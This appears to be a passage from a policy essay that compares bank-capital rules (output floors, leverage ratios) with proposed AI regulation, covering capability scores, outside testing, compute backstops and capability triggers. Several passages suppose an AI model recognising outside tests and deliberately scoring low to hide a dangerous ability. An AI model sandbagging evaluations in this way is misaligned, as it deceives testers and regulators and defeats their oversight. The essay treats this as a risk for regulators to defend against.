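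Some duties exist because models improve quickly, and a regulator could safely relax those when progress slows. Yearly retesting may then be enough where monthly retesting was necessary before, and inspectors could spend less time inside each company. Security, safeguards against misuse and the separate triggers for dangerous abilities should depend on what a model can do, regardless of the pace of progress.

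### How often weights need revising

The Basel Committee took 16 years to replace its first set of risk weights, but AI regulators will have much less time. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising about tenfold a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

Suppose a regulator sets its weights using evidence about a model with a 27-hour horizon, and one attack it worries about would take a skilled person 100 hours. The table assumes that the trend continues, that the attack resembles METR's tasks, and that success falls with task length as in the earlier example of a two-hour horizon.

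| Age of the evidence | Leading time horizon | Chance of completing the 100-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| New | 27 hours | 21% |
| 3 months | 48 hours | 32% |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 46% |
| 12 months | 272 hours | 73% |
| 18 months | 864 hours | 90% |

A weight that seemed right for an attack with a 21% chance of success would be far too low a year later. If the regulator revises weights yearly but needs six months to collect evidence and consult companies, the weights would be six months out of date when they take effect and 18 months out of date by the time they are replaced.

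The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of METR's analysis that he tried. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold a year. He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate. The past trend also doesn't guarantee the next year's growth.

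The weights need frequent revision because they depend on how ability turns into harm, and the tests need it because models outgrow them. The scale of ability can stay fixed, since a 100-hour horizon means the same thing in 2026 and 2027. A regulator could review the weights and tests every three months, with an extra review whenever the leading horizon has doubled since the last one. It could publish in advance how the weights will change at 50, 100 and 200 hours so that companies can plan. It could also set each weight for the ability it expects at the end of the review period, so that the lag between reviews makes the rule too strict instead of too lax.

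### Slowing down during a race

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to give it time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary.

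Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company will sometimes slow down despite competition. At METR's doubling rate, leading time horizons rise by about 30% in six weeks, so Anthropic could fall behind if its rivals keep going. But Anthropic chose to delay voluntarily, nine months after dropping its earlier commitments to pause, and nothing obliges its competitors to follow.

The delay may also do little to slow the technology. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a projection by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so it can keep looking for better methods to use when training begins. The estimate doesn't measure the main benefit, which would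 be better security and alignment in the next model.

Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland projects that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, with wide uncertainty.

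A waiting period tightens as progress speeds up, as a countercyclical buffer needs to, and it does so without an index or a decision by officials. If a developer produces a new model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capabilities research for 8% of the time, and the share rises to 23% if it produces one every two months. The rule would still need a definition of a new model, since a developer that improved an old one in many small steps might never have to wait.

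A legal waiting period would also bind a company's domestic rivals, so none of them would have to slow down alone, but it would not bind developers in China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

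## Floors and backstops: limiting what a favourable measurement can save

Slower AI development would leave more time for testing models, but some measurements would still understate risk, accidentally or deliberately. Bank regulators face the same problem with the models banks use to measure their own risk. Besides correcting those models, regulators limit how far a bank can reduce its required capital by reporting low risk.

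### The output floor

Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA) are the higher of two figures:

$$\text{RWA} = \max\left(\text{RWA}_{\text{modelled}},\; 0.725 \times \text{RWA}_{\text{standardised}}\right)$$

The first figure comes from the methods the bank normally uses, including its approved internal models. The second uses only the regulator's weights.

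Suppose two banks each lend €1 billion to companies without credit ratings. The standardised risk weight is 100%, so each bank's floor is €725 million. The table uses the risk weights worked out earlier for default estimates of 1% and 0.1%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Modelled RWA | €923 million | €297 million |
| RWA after the floor | €923 million | €725 million |
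| Capital at 8%, without the floor | €73.9 million | €23.7 million |
| Capital at 8%, with the floor | €73.9 million | €58.0 million |

The floor doesn't affect Bank A. If Bank B's loans are as risky as Bank A's, the floor cuts the capital Bank B saves with its low estimate from €50.2 million to €15.9 million, removing about two-thirds of the reward for understating risk.

The floor is weaker because it applies to a bank's total rather than to each group of loans. For the four groups of German company loans described earlier, again with a standardised weight of 100%, the floor would require €5.80 of capital per €100 lent. In the group that banks rated safest, their estimates implied €1.90 and actual defaults implied €6.10, so a floor on that group alone would have closed most of the gap. But a bank with equal amounts in all four groups would have a modelled requirement of €6.50, already above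 the floor. The floor would therefore add nothing, although actual defaults implied €9.40.

The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* introduce the floor gradually, from 50% in 2023 to 70% in 2027 and 72.5% in 2028. During that period, supervisors may stop the floor from raising a bank's risk-weighted assets by more than 25%. In the Committee's example, a bank's risk-weighted assets are 76 when modelled and 140 under the standardised approach. The full floor would raise the 76 to 101.5, but the temporary cap limits it to 95.

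### The leverage ratio

An output floor is only as reliable as the standardised weights used to calculate it. If a bank holds €1 billion of its own government's bonds at a zero weight, the floor for those bonds is zero. The leverage ratio covers this case because it ignores the weights. It divides Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity, by the bank's total exposure, including derivatives and off-balance-sheet commitments. The Basel Committee's *Calculation* requires a ratio of at least 3%, so the bank needs €30 million of capital for those bonds.

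The weighted rules require Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. Judged by these minimums alone, the 3% leverage ratio is stricter for any bank whose average risk weight is below 50%. The Basel Committee calls the leverage ratio a "backstop", and most large banks are well above the minimum. Large banks' leverage ratios averaged 6.1% in June 2025, according to the Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026).

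### Which ratio predicted bank failures

Of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 failed or needed government help in the crisis that followed. In 2012 two Bank of England officials compared these 37 with the rest. The two groups' risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly, but the 37 banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

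Among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. US banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have pushed some of them towards risks that only the weighted ratio reflected. Small banks' risks may also be easier to weight. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* found a similar split among 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones.

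The two officials also tested how much data a complicated predictor needs. They fitted a model with five measures of a bank's health to a sample of 100 banks and used it to predict failures among other banks. It did worse than any of the five measures alone, and worse than assuming the same failure rate for every bank. With 1,000 banks it beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, likewise conclude that simple methods can beat complex ones, especially when extreme losses are common or data are scarce. Data are scarce for an AI regulator, which has far fewer than 1,000 disasters to learn from.

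Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10*, found that which measure better predicts bank failure depends on how close a crisis is. They studied 589 banks in 16 countries, 178 of which went bankrupt, merged under pressure or received a government rescue. At the end of 2005, when few people expected a crisis, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets helped predict which banks would fail, and the leverage ratio did not. A year later, when trouble was more visible, only the leverage ratio helped. Mariathasan and Merrouche think weak banks had adjusted their risk weights to look stable.

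A less suspicious explanation for part of this is that risk weights may be better at predicting failure further ahead. *Capital ratios as predictors of bank failure* used US data from 1988 to 1993, before banks could use their own models for credit risk, and found that simple ratios did as well as weighted ones over one or two years but were less accurate over longer periods. Still, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that the two measures performed about equally at banks outside Basel II, whatever the risk of a crisis, which fits their explanation better. The weights carry real information, but it may be least reliable when banks are in trouble, which is a good reason to use both measures.

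### The case against floors

A floor penalises banks whose loans really are safe. If Bank B's estimate of 0.1% is right, the floor more than doubles its capital requirement unnecessarily. It also removes Bank B's incentive to choose safe borrowers, since it could lend to companies with a default rate of 0.5%, at higher interest, without needing more capital. Sweden's financial regulator warned in 2015 that a strict floor or leverage ratio could leave the country with "a smaller, but riskier banking system".

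Grill, Lang and Smith (2016), in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, studied EU banks between 2005 and 2014. After the Basel Committee announced the leverage ratio at the end of 2009, banks with ratios below 3% increased their risk-weighted assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets more than they otherwise would have. But they also raised capital, and Grill and colleagues estimate that this reduced the banks' chance of distress by much more than the extra risk increased it. The risk-weighted capital rules still applied, which limited how much risk a bank could add. The study measures risk with the same weights that banks can game, so it would miss a move towards riskier assets with the same weight.

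Kiema and Jokivuolle (2011), in *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability*, used a theoretical model to calculate that a 3% leverage ratio would leave interest rates and the volume of both safe and risky lending essentially unchanged.

Floors also weaken the incentive to build good models. Once the floor sets a bank's requirement, a more accurate model saves it no capital. Banks would still build models because they need them to price loans, but they might invest less in the details that supervisors care about.

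A minimum capital requirement can make banks more honest in the risk reports that still matter. *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) showed this for cases where supervisors have trouble detecting or punishing dishonest banks. Suppose a bank gains €2 million by understating its risk, and supervisors catch one such bank in ten. A fine has to exceed €20 million to deter it. A bank with only €10 million of its own money can't pay that, but one that must hold €30 million can. Owners with more to lose are also less willing to gamble.

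The first objection is less persuasive than it sounds for Europe's safest-looking loans, because a floor has its largest effect where the German banks' estimates were least reliable.

### Where the floor stands in December 2026

The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the output floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by October 2025. Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe's next chore* that the United States has rejected it. The rejection matters less for credit risk, because the US proposal of March 2026 would abolish the internal models that a floor is meant to limit. US banks would have to use the full standardised figure, while a European bank could go down to 72.5% of its standardised figure. But US banks could still model their trading risk.

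The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary reliefs lasting until the end of 2032. One relief cuts the standardised weight for a company without a credit rating from 100% to 65% if the bank estimates its default rate at 0.5% or less. This brings the bank's own estimate back into a calculation designed to exclude it. With the relief, Bank B's floor falls to €471 million and its capital requirement to €37.7 million. If its loans are as risky as Bank A's, underestimating the risk saves it €36.2 million in capital, more than twice as much as under the full floor.

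Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the average effect of the fully phased-in rules at 8% by 2033. Making the temporary reliefs permanent would reduce requirements more than the other reform options (Walker, 2026, *Rewriting the output floor*). France's bank regulator wants permanent changes, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). The European Banking Authority aims to give its advice on revising the capital rules before the end of the year (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*).

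On 1 December the French regulator's deputy head argued that the European Central Bank's review and later repairs to credit models had already dealt with unjustified differences between banks (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). The review did correct many models, but only ones that inspectors examined. A floor also limits errors in the models that banks build afterwards.

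The UK has chosen the same 72.5%, as the PRA, its bank regulator, sets out in *Output floor*. In January 2025 the PRA postponed the start to 1 January 2027 but kept 1 January 2030 as the date for the full floor.

### A minimum score from outside tests

The closest AI counterpart to the output floor is a standard set of tests that outsiders run on every covered model. For each ability, the regulator would use the higher of two ratings:

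$$r_i = \max(d_i,\; o_i + m_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the developer's rating for ability $i$, $o_i$ is the outside rating and $m_i$ is a safety margin. Taking the higher rating for each ability avoids the weakness of a floor on the total, where caution about one ability can hide an underestimate of another.

Banks can get a discount of up to 27.5% from the standardised figure, but an AI developer should face an added margin instead. Standardised bank weights are often higher than modelled ones, whereas a standard AI test will probably score a model too low, because testers with limited time and tools rarely bring out everything it can do. If longer investigations usually find up to six points more than the standard test, the margin should be about six points.

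The complaint about penalising safe firms has less force for AI models. A standardised risk weight is a guess about a borrower, whereas a model that writes a working exploit in testing has shown that it can, unless it memorised the answer. The margin could still be too high for some models, so a developer should be able to replace it with the result of a longer outside investigation. That would also give developers a reason to want better measurement.

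Outside tests fail in the same way as the developer's own if the model recognises them and deliberately does badly. Secret questions that change regularly make it harder to train a model for the test, but they may not stop the model from recognising the test. The regulator therefore also needs a measure that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

### Training compute as a backstop

Training compute can play the part of the leverage ratio. Suppose a regulator gives every model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations a minimum score of

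$$B = 50 + 10\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{26}}\right)$$

where $C$ is its training compute. Under the earlier schedule of testing duties, a model would need at least 100 hours of outside testing at 10²⁵ operations, 200 at 10²⁶ and 400 at 10²⁷. Trimming a training run of 10²⁶ operations by 2% would save about one hour. A step of 100 hours remains at 10²⁵, but it is far smaller than the steps in current law.

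Responding to a report on frontier AI, the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that compute is a good first filter because it is clear, difficult to evade and strongly correlated with advanced capabilities. They recommend combining it with capability tests, which follow risk more closely but are harder to define and carry out.

The AI developer Cohere had already argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that better data and training methods can raise ability without more compute, and that thresholds invite gaming. Its example was Llama-3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. That comparison overstates the problem, because a small model trained on much more text can use a lot of compute. But the general point was right, and three developments have since made it more important.

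Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵ in about two years. If it falls by a factor of nine each year, the same drop will take about one year. METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that a fixed compute figure could go out of date sooner than past trends imply.

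A regulator could lower the figure each year, but it would then cover many more models, including harmless ones. Arnold and Bernardo suggest regular reviews with predictable procedures, and exemptions for models that have not materially contributed to a risk after months of use. Such an exemption makes sense for common harms like fraud, but months without a disaster are much weaker evidence about pathogens.

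Distillation is harder to deal with, because the training compute of a small model like DeepSeek's doesn't include the work that went into the larger model it learned from. A regulator could add the larger model's compute, but the two models may belong to different companies, and thousands of small models might then each need hundreds of hours of testing. Arnold and Bernardo would merge duplicate paperwork for similar models but extend rules about specific dangers to distilled ones. A regulator would then rely on outside tests and separate triggers for distilled models.

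A model's training compute doesn't include the extra computing used while it runs, which raised o3's score on ARC Prize's puzzles. Arnold and Bernardo reply that, for any fixed amount of running-time compute, models with more training still tend to do better. So training compute is still useful for ranking models, but it can badly understate what the best-funded users can get from them. Outside testers should run each model with as much computing as a serious attacker could afford.

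A test based on research spending would fill part of the gap. A company that develops efficient methods still pays for researchers and experiments, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test would cover it even if its final training runs were small. The regulator could require at least 200 hours of testing for the strongest model of any such company. Neither measure would cover a small company that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

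Both measures will also cover some harmless models, so the backstop should require only testing and reporting. These cost little compared with training a frontier model, and they help to find out whether the model is dangerous. The backstop should not block a release, because size alone is poor evidence of danger.

### Separate triggers for dangerous capabilities

Suppose the separate trigger for biology is 80, and any model rated at least that high must meet strict requirements for security and release.

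Developers just above the trigger will want a slightly lower rating, like the banks that shrink in December. One remedy is to use the upper end of the testers' range, as Mehta does. If testers rate a model at 76, give or take five points, its upper rating of 81 sets off the trigger at 80. The developer then has a reason to offer better access, which might narrow the range. If the trigger used the central estimate, the developer would have little reason to help the testers, because 76 is already below 80.

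Adding triggers increases false alarms. Suppose there are ten triggers, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. If the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless models will set off at least one trigger. Requiring a second independent test to confirm each alarm cuts this to about 2.5%, but it also misses more dangerous models. If each test catches 90% of them, both tests together will flag only 81%.

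The right choice depends on the harm. For ordinary hacking, a regulator could wait for the second test, but for pathogens it should apply the restrictions after one alarm and lift them if further testing shows the alarm was false.

Abilities can reinforce one another, so some dangers need a joint trigger. A regulator could set one for any product that scores at least 65 in both cyber and autonomy, even if the two abilities come from different models. The regulator can't cover every pair, so it should choose the few for which it can describe a plausible route to serious harm.

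### One model and three checks

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ operations. The four abilities have equal weight, the outside ratings already include the safety margin, and the biology trigger is 80.

| | Developer's rating | Outside rating | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 56 | 84 | 84 |
| Cyber | 60 | 52 | 60 |
| AI research | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Autonomy | 50 | 44 | 50 |
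| Weighted score | 54 | 57 | 61 |
| Hours of outside testing | 264 | 325 | 429 |

Under its own ratings, the developer would have to do 264 hours of testing. A floor on the total score would raise this to 325, and taking the higher rating for each ability raises it to 429. The compute backstop has no effect because its minimum score of 60 requires only 400 hours. The biology rating of 84 also sets off the separate trigger, so the developer must meet the security and release requirements.

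Suppose the model recognises the outside biology test and deliberately scores only 56 with the margin included. The weighted score drops to 54, but the compute backstop still requires 400 hours of testing instead of 264. The backstop doesn't set off the biology trigger, because compute doesn't indicate which dangerous abilities a model has. The extra 136 hours give testers another chance to find the hidden ability, for example by training a copy of the model on similar biology tasks. If they find nothing, the developer can release a dangerous model without breaking any of the three rules.

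## A combined scheme worked through for three developers

Those three checks apply at a single moment, before a developer has had time to change the model or repeat a trick. The scheme below combines them with safeguards that work over time. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any company spending over $1 billion a year on AI research, and any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Other models above 10²³ operations get a 20-hour screening |
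| Outside tests | Testers chosen by the regulator rate each whole product from 0 to 100 on four abilities. Models used only internally count as products |
| Narrow steps | 100 hours of outside testing at a score of 40, doubling every ten points |
| Repeated measurement | New tests every three months and before any major change. The year's highest score counts |
| Past underestimates | If two of a product's four forecasts fail, 5 points on every rating next year. If three or four fail, 10 points |
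| Minimum score | 50 for a company spending over $1 billion, and the compute formula for large models |
| Separate triggers | 80 in any ability, or 65 in both cyber and autonomy. Either brings strict security and release requirements and at least 200 hours of testing |
| Revision | Weights and tests reviewed every three months |

For each ability $i$, the rating and the total score are

$$r_i = \max(d_i,\; o_i + 6) + p \qquad S = \max\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\textstyle\sum_i r_i,\; B\right)$$

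where $d_i$ is the developer's forecast of the highest rating anyone will get within a year, $o_i$ is the outside result, $p$ is the penalty for past underestimates and $B$ is the minimum score. The regulator rounds $S$ up to a whole number. It adds the penalty last, so a developer can't cancel it by forecasting lower.

### Alder, Birch and Cedar

Alder and Birch are two large hypothetical developers whose products can do the same things. With its best tools, each product scores 62 for biology, 78 for cyber, 66 for AI research and 70 for autonomy. Each company earns $1 billion a year from its product and spends $2.7 billion on research. Alder uses one model, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and its forecasts are accurate.

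Birch has restructured to lower its score:

1. It trained two models with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations each. One has the biology and cyber abilities, the other has the AI research and autonomy, and each rates 30 on the remaining two. The product passes work between them.
2. It holds back tools that add 12 points to every rating until after launch, then tells the regulator that they are a minor change.
3. It divides its research among three subsidiaries that spend $900 million each.

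Cedar is a small company with a $50 million budget. Its model for vaccine design took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and rates 88 for biology and 20 for everything else.

The table compares four designs. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the company-level rule covers developers that spend more than $1 billion on research. To make the comparison fair, both impose the strict requirements and 746 hours of testing, the amount Alder must do under the combined scheme. The plain weighted score relies on the developer's own tests of each model at launch and applies the strict requirements at a total of 65 or more.

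| | Compute threshold | Company-level rule | Plain weighted score | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 746 hours, strict requirements | 746 hours, strict requirements | 746 hours, strict requirements | 746 hours, strict requirements |
| Birch | Nothing | 746 hours, strict requirements | Nothing | 325 hours at launch. Within three months, 421 more and strict requirements |
| Cedar | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 220 hours, strict requirements |
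| Birch's saving | Everything | Nothing | Everything | No hours, but up to three months' delay |

Under the plain weighted score, Birch's two models score 38 and 37, just below the testing threshold of 40. Cedar also scores 37, despite having the most dangerous single ability of the three.

Under the combined scheme, outsiders test Birch's product as a whole. Without the extra tools it scores 57 at launch, and its ratings of 66 for cyber and 58 for autonomy don't set off the joint trigger. In the next quarterly test it scores the full 69, and the trigger applies.

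The 746 hours of testing cost only $373,000 at $500 an hour. If the strict requirements delay a launch by two months, a product like Birch's loses $167 million in revenue. Most of what Birch saves under the two weakest designs therefore comes from avoiding the strict requirements, and the combined scheme doesn't completely prevent that saving. If Birch uses its three months to prepare, it may avoid the delay and keep most of the $167 million.

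The developer can do this only once, because all four of its forecasts failed and its next product therefore gets ten extra points on every rating. The same trick would then produce ratings of 76 for cyber and 68 for autonomy, enough to set off the joint trigger at launch, and initial testing would rise from 325 hours to 650.

The company-level rule is the most effective one against Birch, but it misses Cedar entirely. Courts would probably treat Birch's three subsidiaries as one company, and Birch would have to meet every obligation from the first day.

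### Removing one safeguard at a time

| Safeguard removed | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | 246 hours from the minimum score, no trigger | No trigger unless it reports itself |
| Testing the product as a whole | 400 hours, no trigger | No change |
| Repeated measurement | 325 hours, no trigger | No change |
| Penalty for past underestimates | Can delay the strict requirements every year | No change |
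| Minimum score | No change while the tests work | No change |
| Separate triggers | 746 hours, no strict requirements | 20-hour screening only |
| Narrow steps | Small change in hours | No change |
| Revision | No change at first | No change at first |

The separate triggers matter most because they impose the expensive obligations and are the only part of the scheme that restricts Cedar. But Birch has to meet those obligations only if outsiders test its whole product more than once.

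The minimum score matters only if the tests fail, in which case Birch would still owe 246 hours. Narrow steps would matter more to a developer near the edge of a wide step. If scores from 40 to 59 required 200 hours and scores from 60 to 79 required 800, a developer could lower its score from 61 to 59 and owe 600 fewer hours.

Revising the cyber test becomes important later. Suppose its hardest task corresponds to a rating of 70. Even with the six-point margin added, no product could score above 76 on outside tests, so those tests could never set off the trigger at 80.

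Mehta suggests publishing the developer's own figure beside the standardised one, which would take little extra work. Birch's forecast of 57 would then appear next to a tested score of 69, and customers and investors could draw their own conclusions. He would also give outside auditors the right to check the inputs, with penalties for material misreporting.

### The gaming that survives

A model that recognises and underperforms on every test defeats every part of the scheme except the minimum score. Developers can also hide a model that only their staff use, and the regulator would depend on inspections and on employees who speak up to find it.

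Birch could also stop selling the combined product. If it sold only its cyber model and an unrelated company sold the autonomous one, customers could connect the two themselves. No single product would rate 65 on both abilities, so the joint trigger would not apply. Cedar could publish its model from a country outside the scheme.

If a regulator reviews the weights every three months, developers also have four chances a year to argue for a lower weight on whatever their products do best. Mehta lists this kind of capture among the ways his proposal might fail. His remedies include disclosing private meetings, making officials wait before they join a developer, and employing enough machine-learning experts to check companies' claims.

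### Who could run it

Suppose 60 large products a year each need 750 hours of testing and three quarterly retests of 100 hours each, while 300 smaller models need the screening. (Epoch AI's projection implies that nearly 60 new models a year will exceed 10²⁶ operations between 2027 and 2030.) This work would take 69,000 hours a year, or 46 people testing full time, and cost $34.5 million. The regulator would need more staff to revise the weights, inspect companies and defend its decisions in court.

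| Body | Capacity | Access | Powers over firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors | 200 investigations at 65 banks in the ECB's review of internal models | Legal right to confidential records | Approve, correct or limit a bank's model, or withdraw permission to use it |
| EU AI Office | About 40 people in its safety unit in mid-2026, with more joining | Can demand documents and access to models | Order changes, restrict or withdraw a model, impose fines |
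| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary | None |
| US centre | $10 million a year | Voluntary | None |

The EU's AI Office has the powers closest to those of a bank supervisor. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: the Office can demand documents; evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code; and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Office can also interview a company's staff.

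The AI Office has started to use its powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower channel could help the Office find hidden internal models.

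A fine alone would not deter Birch. If its product is its only source of revenue, 3% of turnover is $30 million, less than a fifth of what it could gain by avoiding a two-month delay. The power to take the product off the European market is a much bigger threat.

The Office has far fewer people than this work requires. In June the Commission told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July, Stan gave a slightly lower figure for the unit (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

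With so few people, the Office has to choose which companies to examine. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for Alder and Birch, but it would leave Cedar unexamined. Cedar's model might not even count as general-purpose under EU law if it does little besides biology.

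Britain has the opposite problem. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million in October, but the institute cannot compel a company to share a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned only after 17 days. A bank supervisor doesn't lose access to a bank's records because a foreign government objects. The British government is considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and its AI minister has promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against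 growing AI risks* (2026).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and less than a third of what the testing in this example would cost. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. Mehta proposes that the centre do the technical evaluation in his American pilot, but concedes that it has no mandate to enforce.

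So none of the three could run the scheme today. The most plausible arrangement combines European legal powers with testers from elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still depend on tests run by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. A regulator could instead assign certified private testers and bill the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's accreditation service could certify such firms to requirements that the AI Security Institute helps write. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, so testers in different countries could at least run the same tests in the same way.

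A regulator with this much access could itself be a danger. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reports to spy on developers, demand hidden ways into their models, or punish companies that fall out of favour. He would limit by law what officials can do with the data, let courts review their decisions, and make the regulator's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. The reported pressure on the American centre suggests that these protections should be in place before the regulator receives its powers.

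### The case for a few plain thresholds

An opponent could accept every calculation above and still reject the score, because a simpler set of rules does better than the combined scheme on these three developers. It would add the separate triggers and the 20-hour screening to the company-level rule, and drop the weights. Alder and Birch would owe 746 hours and the strict requirements from the first day, and the biology trigger would still apply to Cedar.

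It would also be easier to enforce. An accountant can check whether a company spent more than $1 billion. The regulator needs experts to defend a score of 69 by justifying the tests, the weights and the six-point margin, and they have to justify them again after every revision. Testers can't reliably tell 69 from 65, yet the scheme attaches different duties to each. A small agency could spend its time arguing over a few points with companies that employ far more specialists.

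A precise number can also give false assurance, a criticism Mehta expects of his own metrics. A minister who sees Cedar's 37 next to Alder's 69 may conclude that Cedar is safe.

The best reply is that simpler rules would still require most of the same testing. A trigger for biology or cyber is useless unless someone tests the product, and Birch's case shows that outsiders must test the whole product repeatedly. Most of the combined scheme's cost therefore comes from testing what models can do. Dropping the weights would avoid some arguments but wouldn't reduce that cost much.

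The weights help the regulator decide how to use its scarce testers. Suppose two more companies spend over $1 billion on research. One sells translation software that scores 30 on every ability, and the other has a product that scores 85 on every ability. The flat rule gives each company 746 hours of testing, while the combined scheme gives the first 200 hours and the second 2,263. Even if a score is off by several points, the combined scheme can still divide the work better than the flat rule.

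Errors in this part of the scheme also cost little. If testers misjudge Alder's total by five points, it owes between 528 and 1,056 hours instead of 746. If the regulator raises the weight on cyber to 40% and cuts the others to 20%, Alder owes 857 hours. If biology gets the extra weight instead, Alder owes 696. These differences cost at most $155,000, which is little for a company with $1 billion in revenue. The narrow steps keep disputes small, though they may look like a claim to precision.

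The same five-point error near a trigger could delay a harmless product by months or lead to the release of a dangerous one. The opponent is therefore right about security and release, which the scheme already leaves to the separate triggers. A rough score is better than a flat rule for deciding how much testing to require, although three or four broad tiers would give much of the same benefit.

A regulator could test whether the score is good enough even for that. Mehta wants written rules that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way, and a trial at a single developer. Two teams could score the same ten products independently. If their totals usually differed by three points, one team would require about 23% more testing than the other, which is tolerable. If they usually differed by ten points, one would require twice as much, and the regulator should use the broad tiers.
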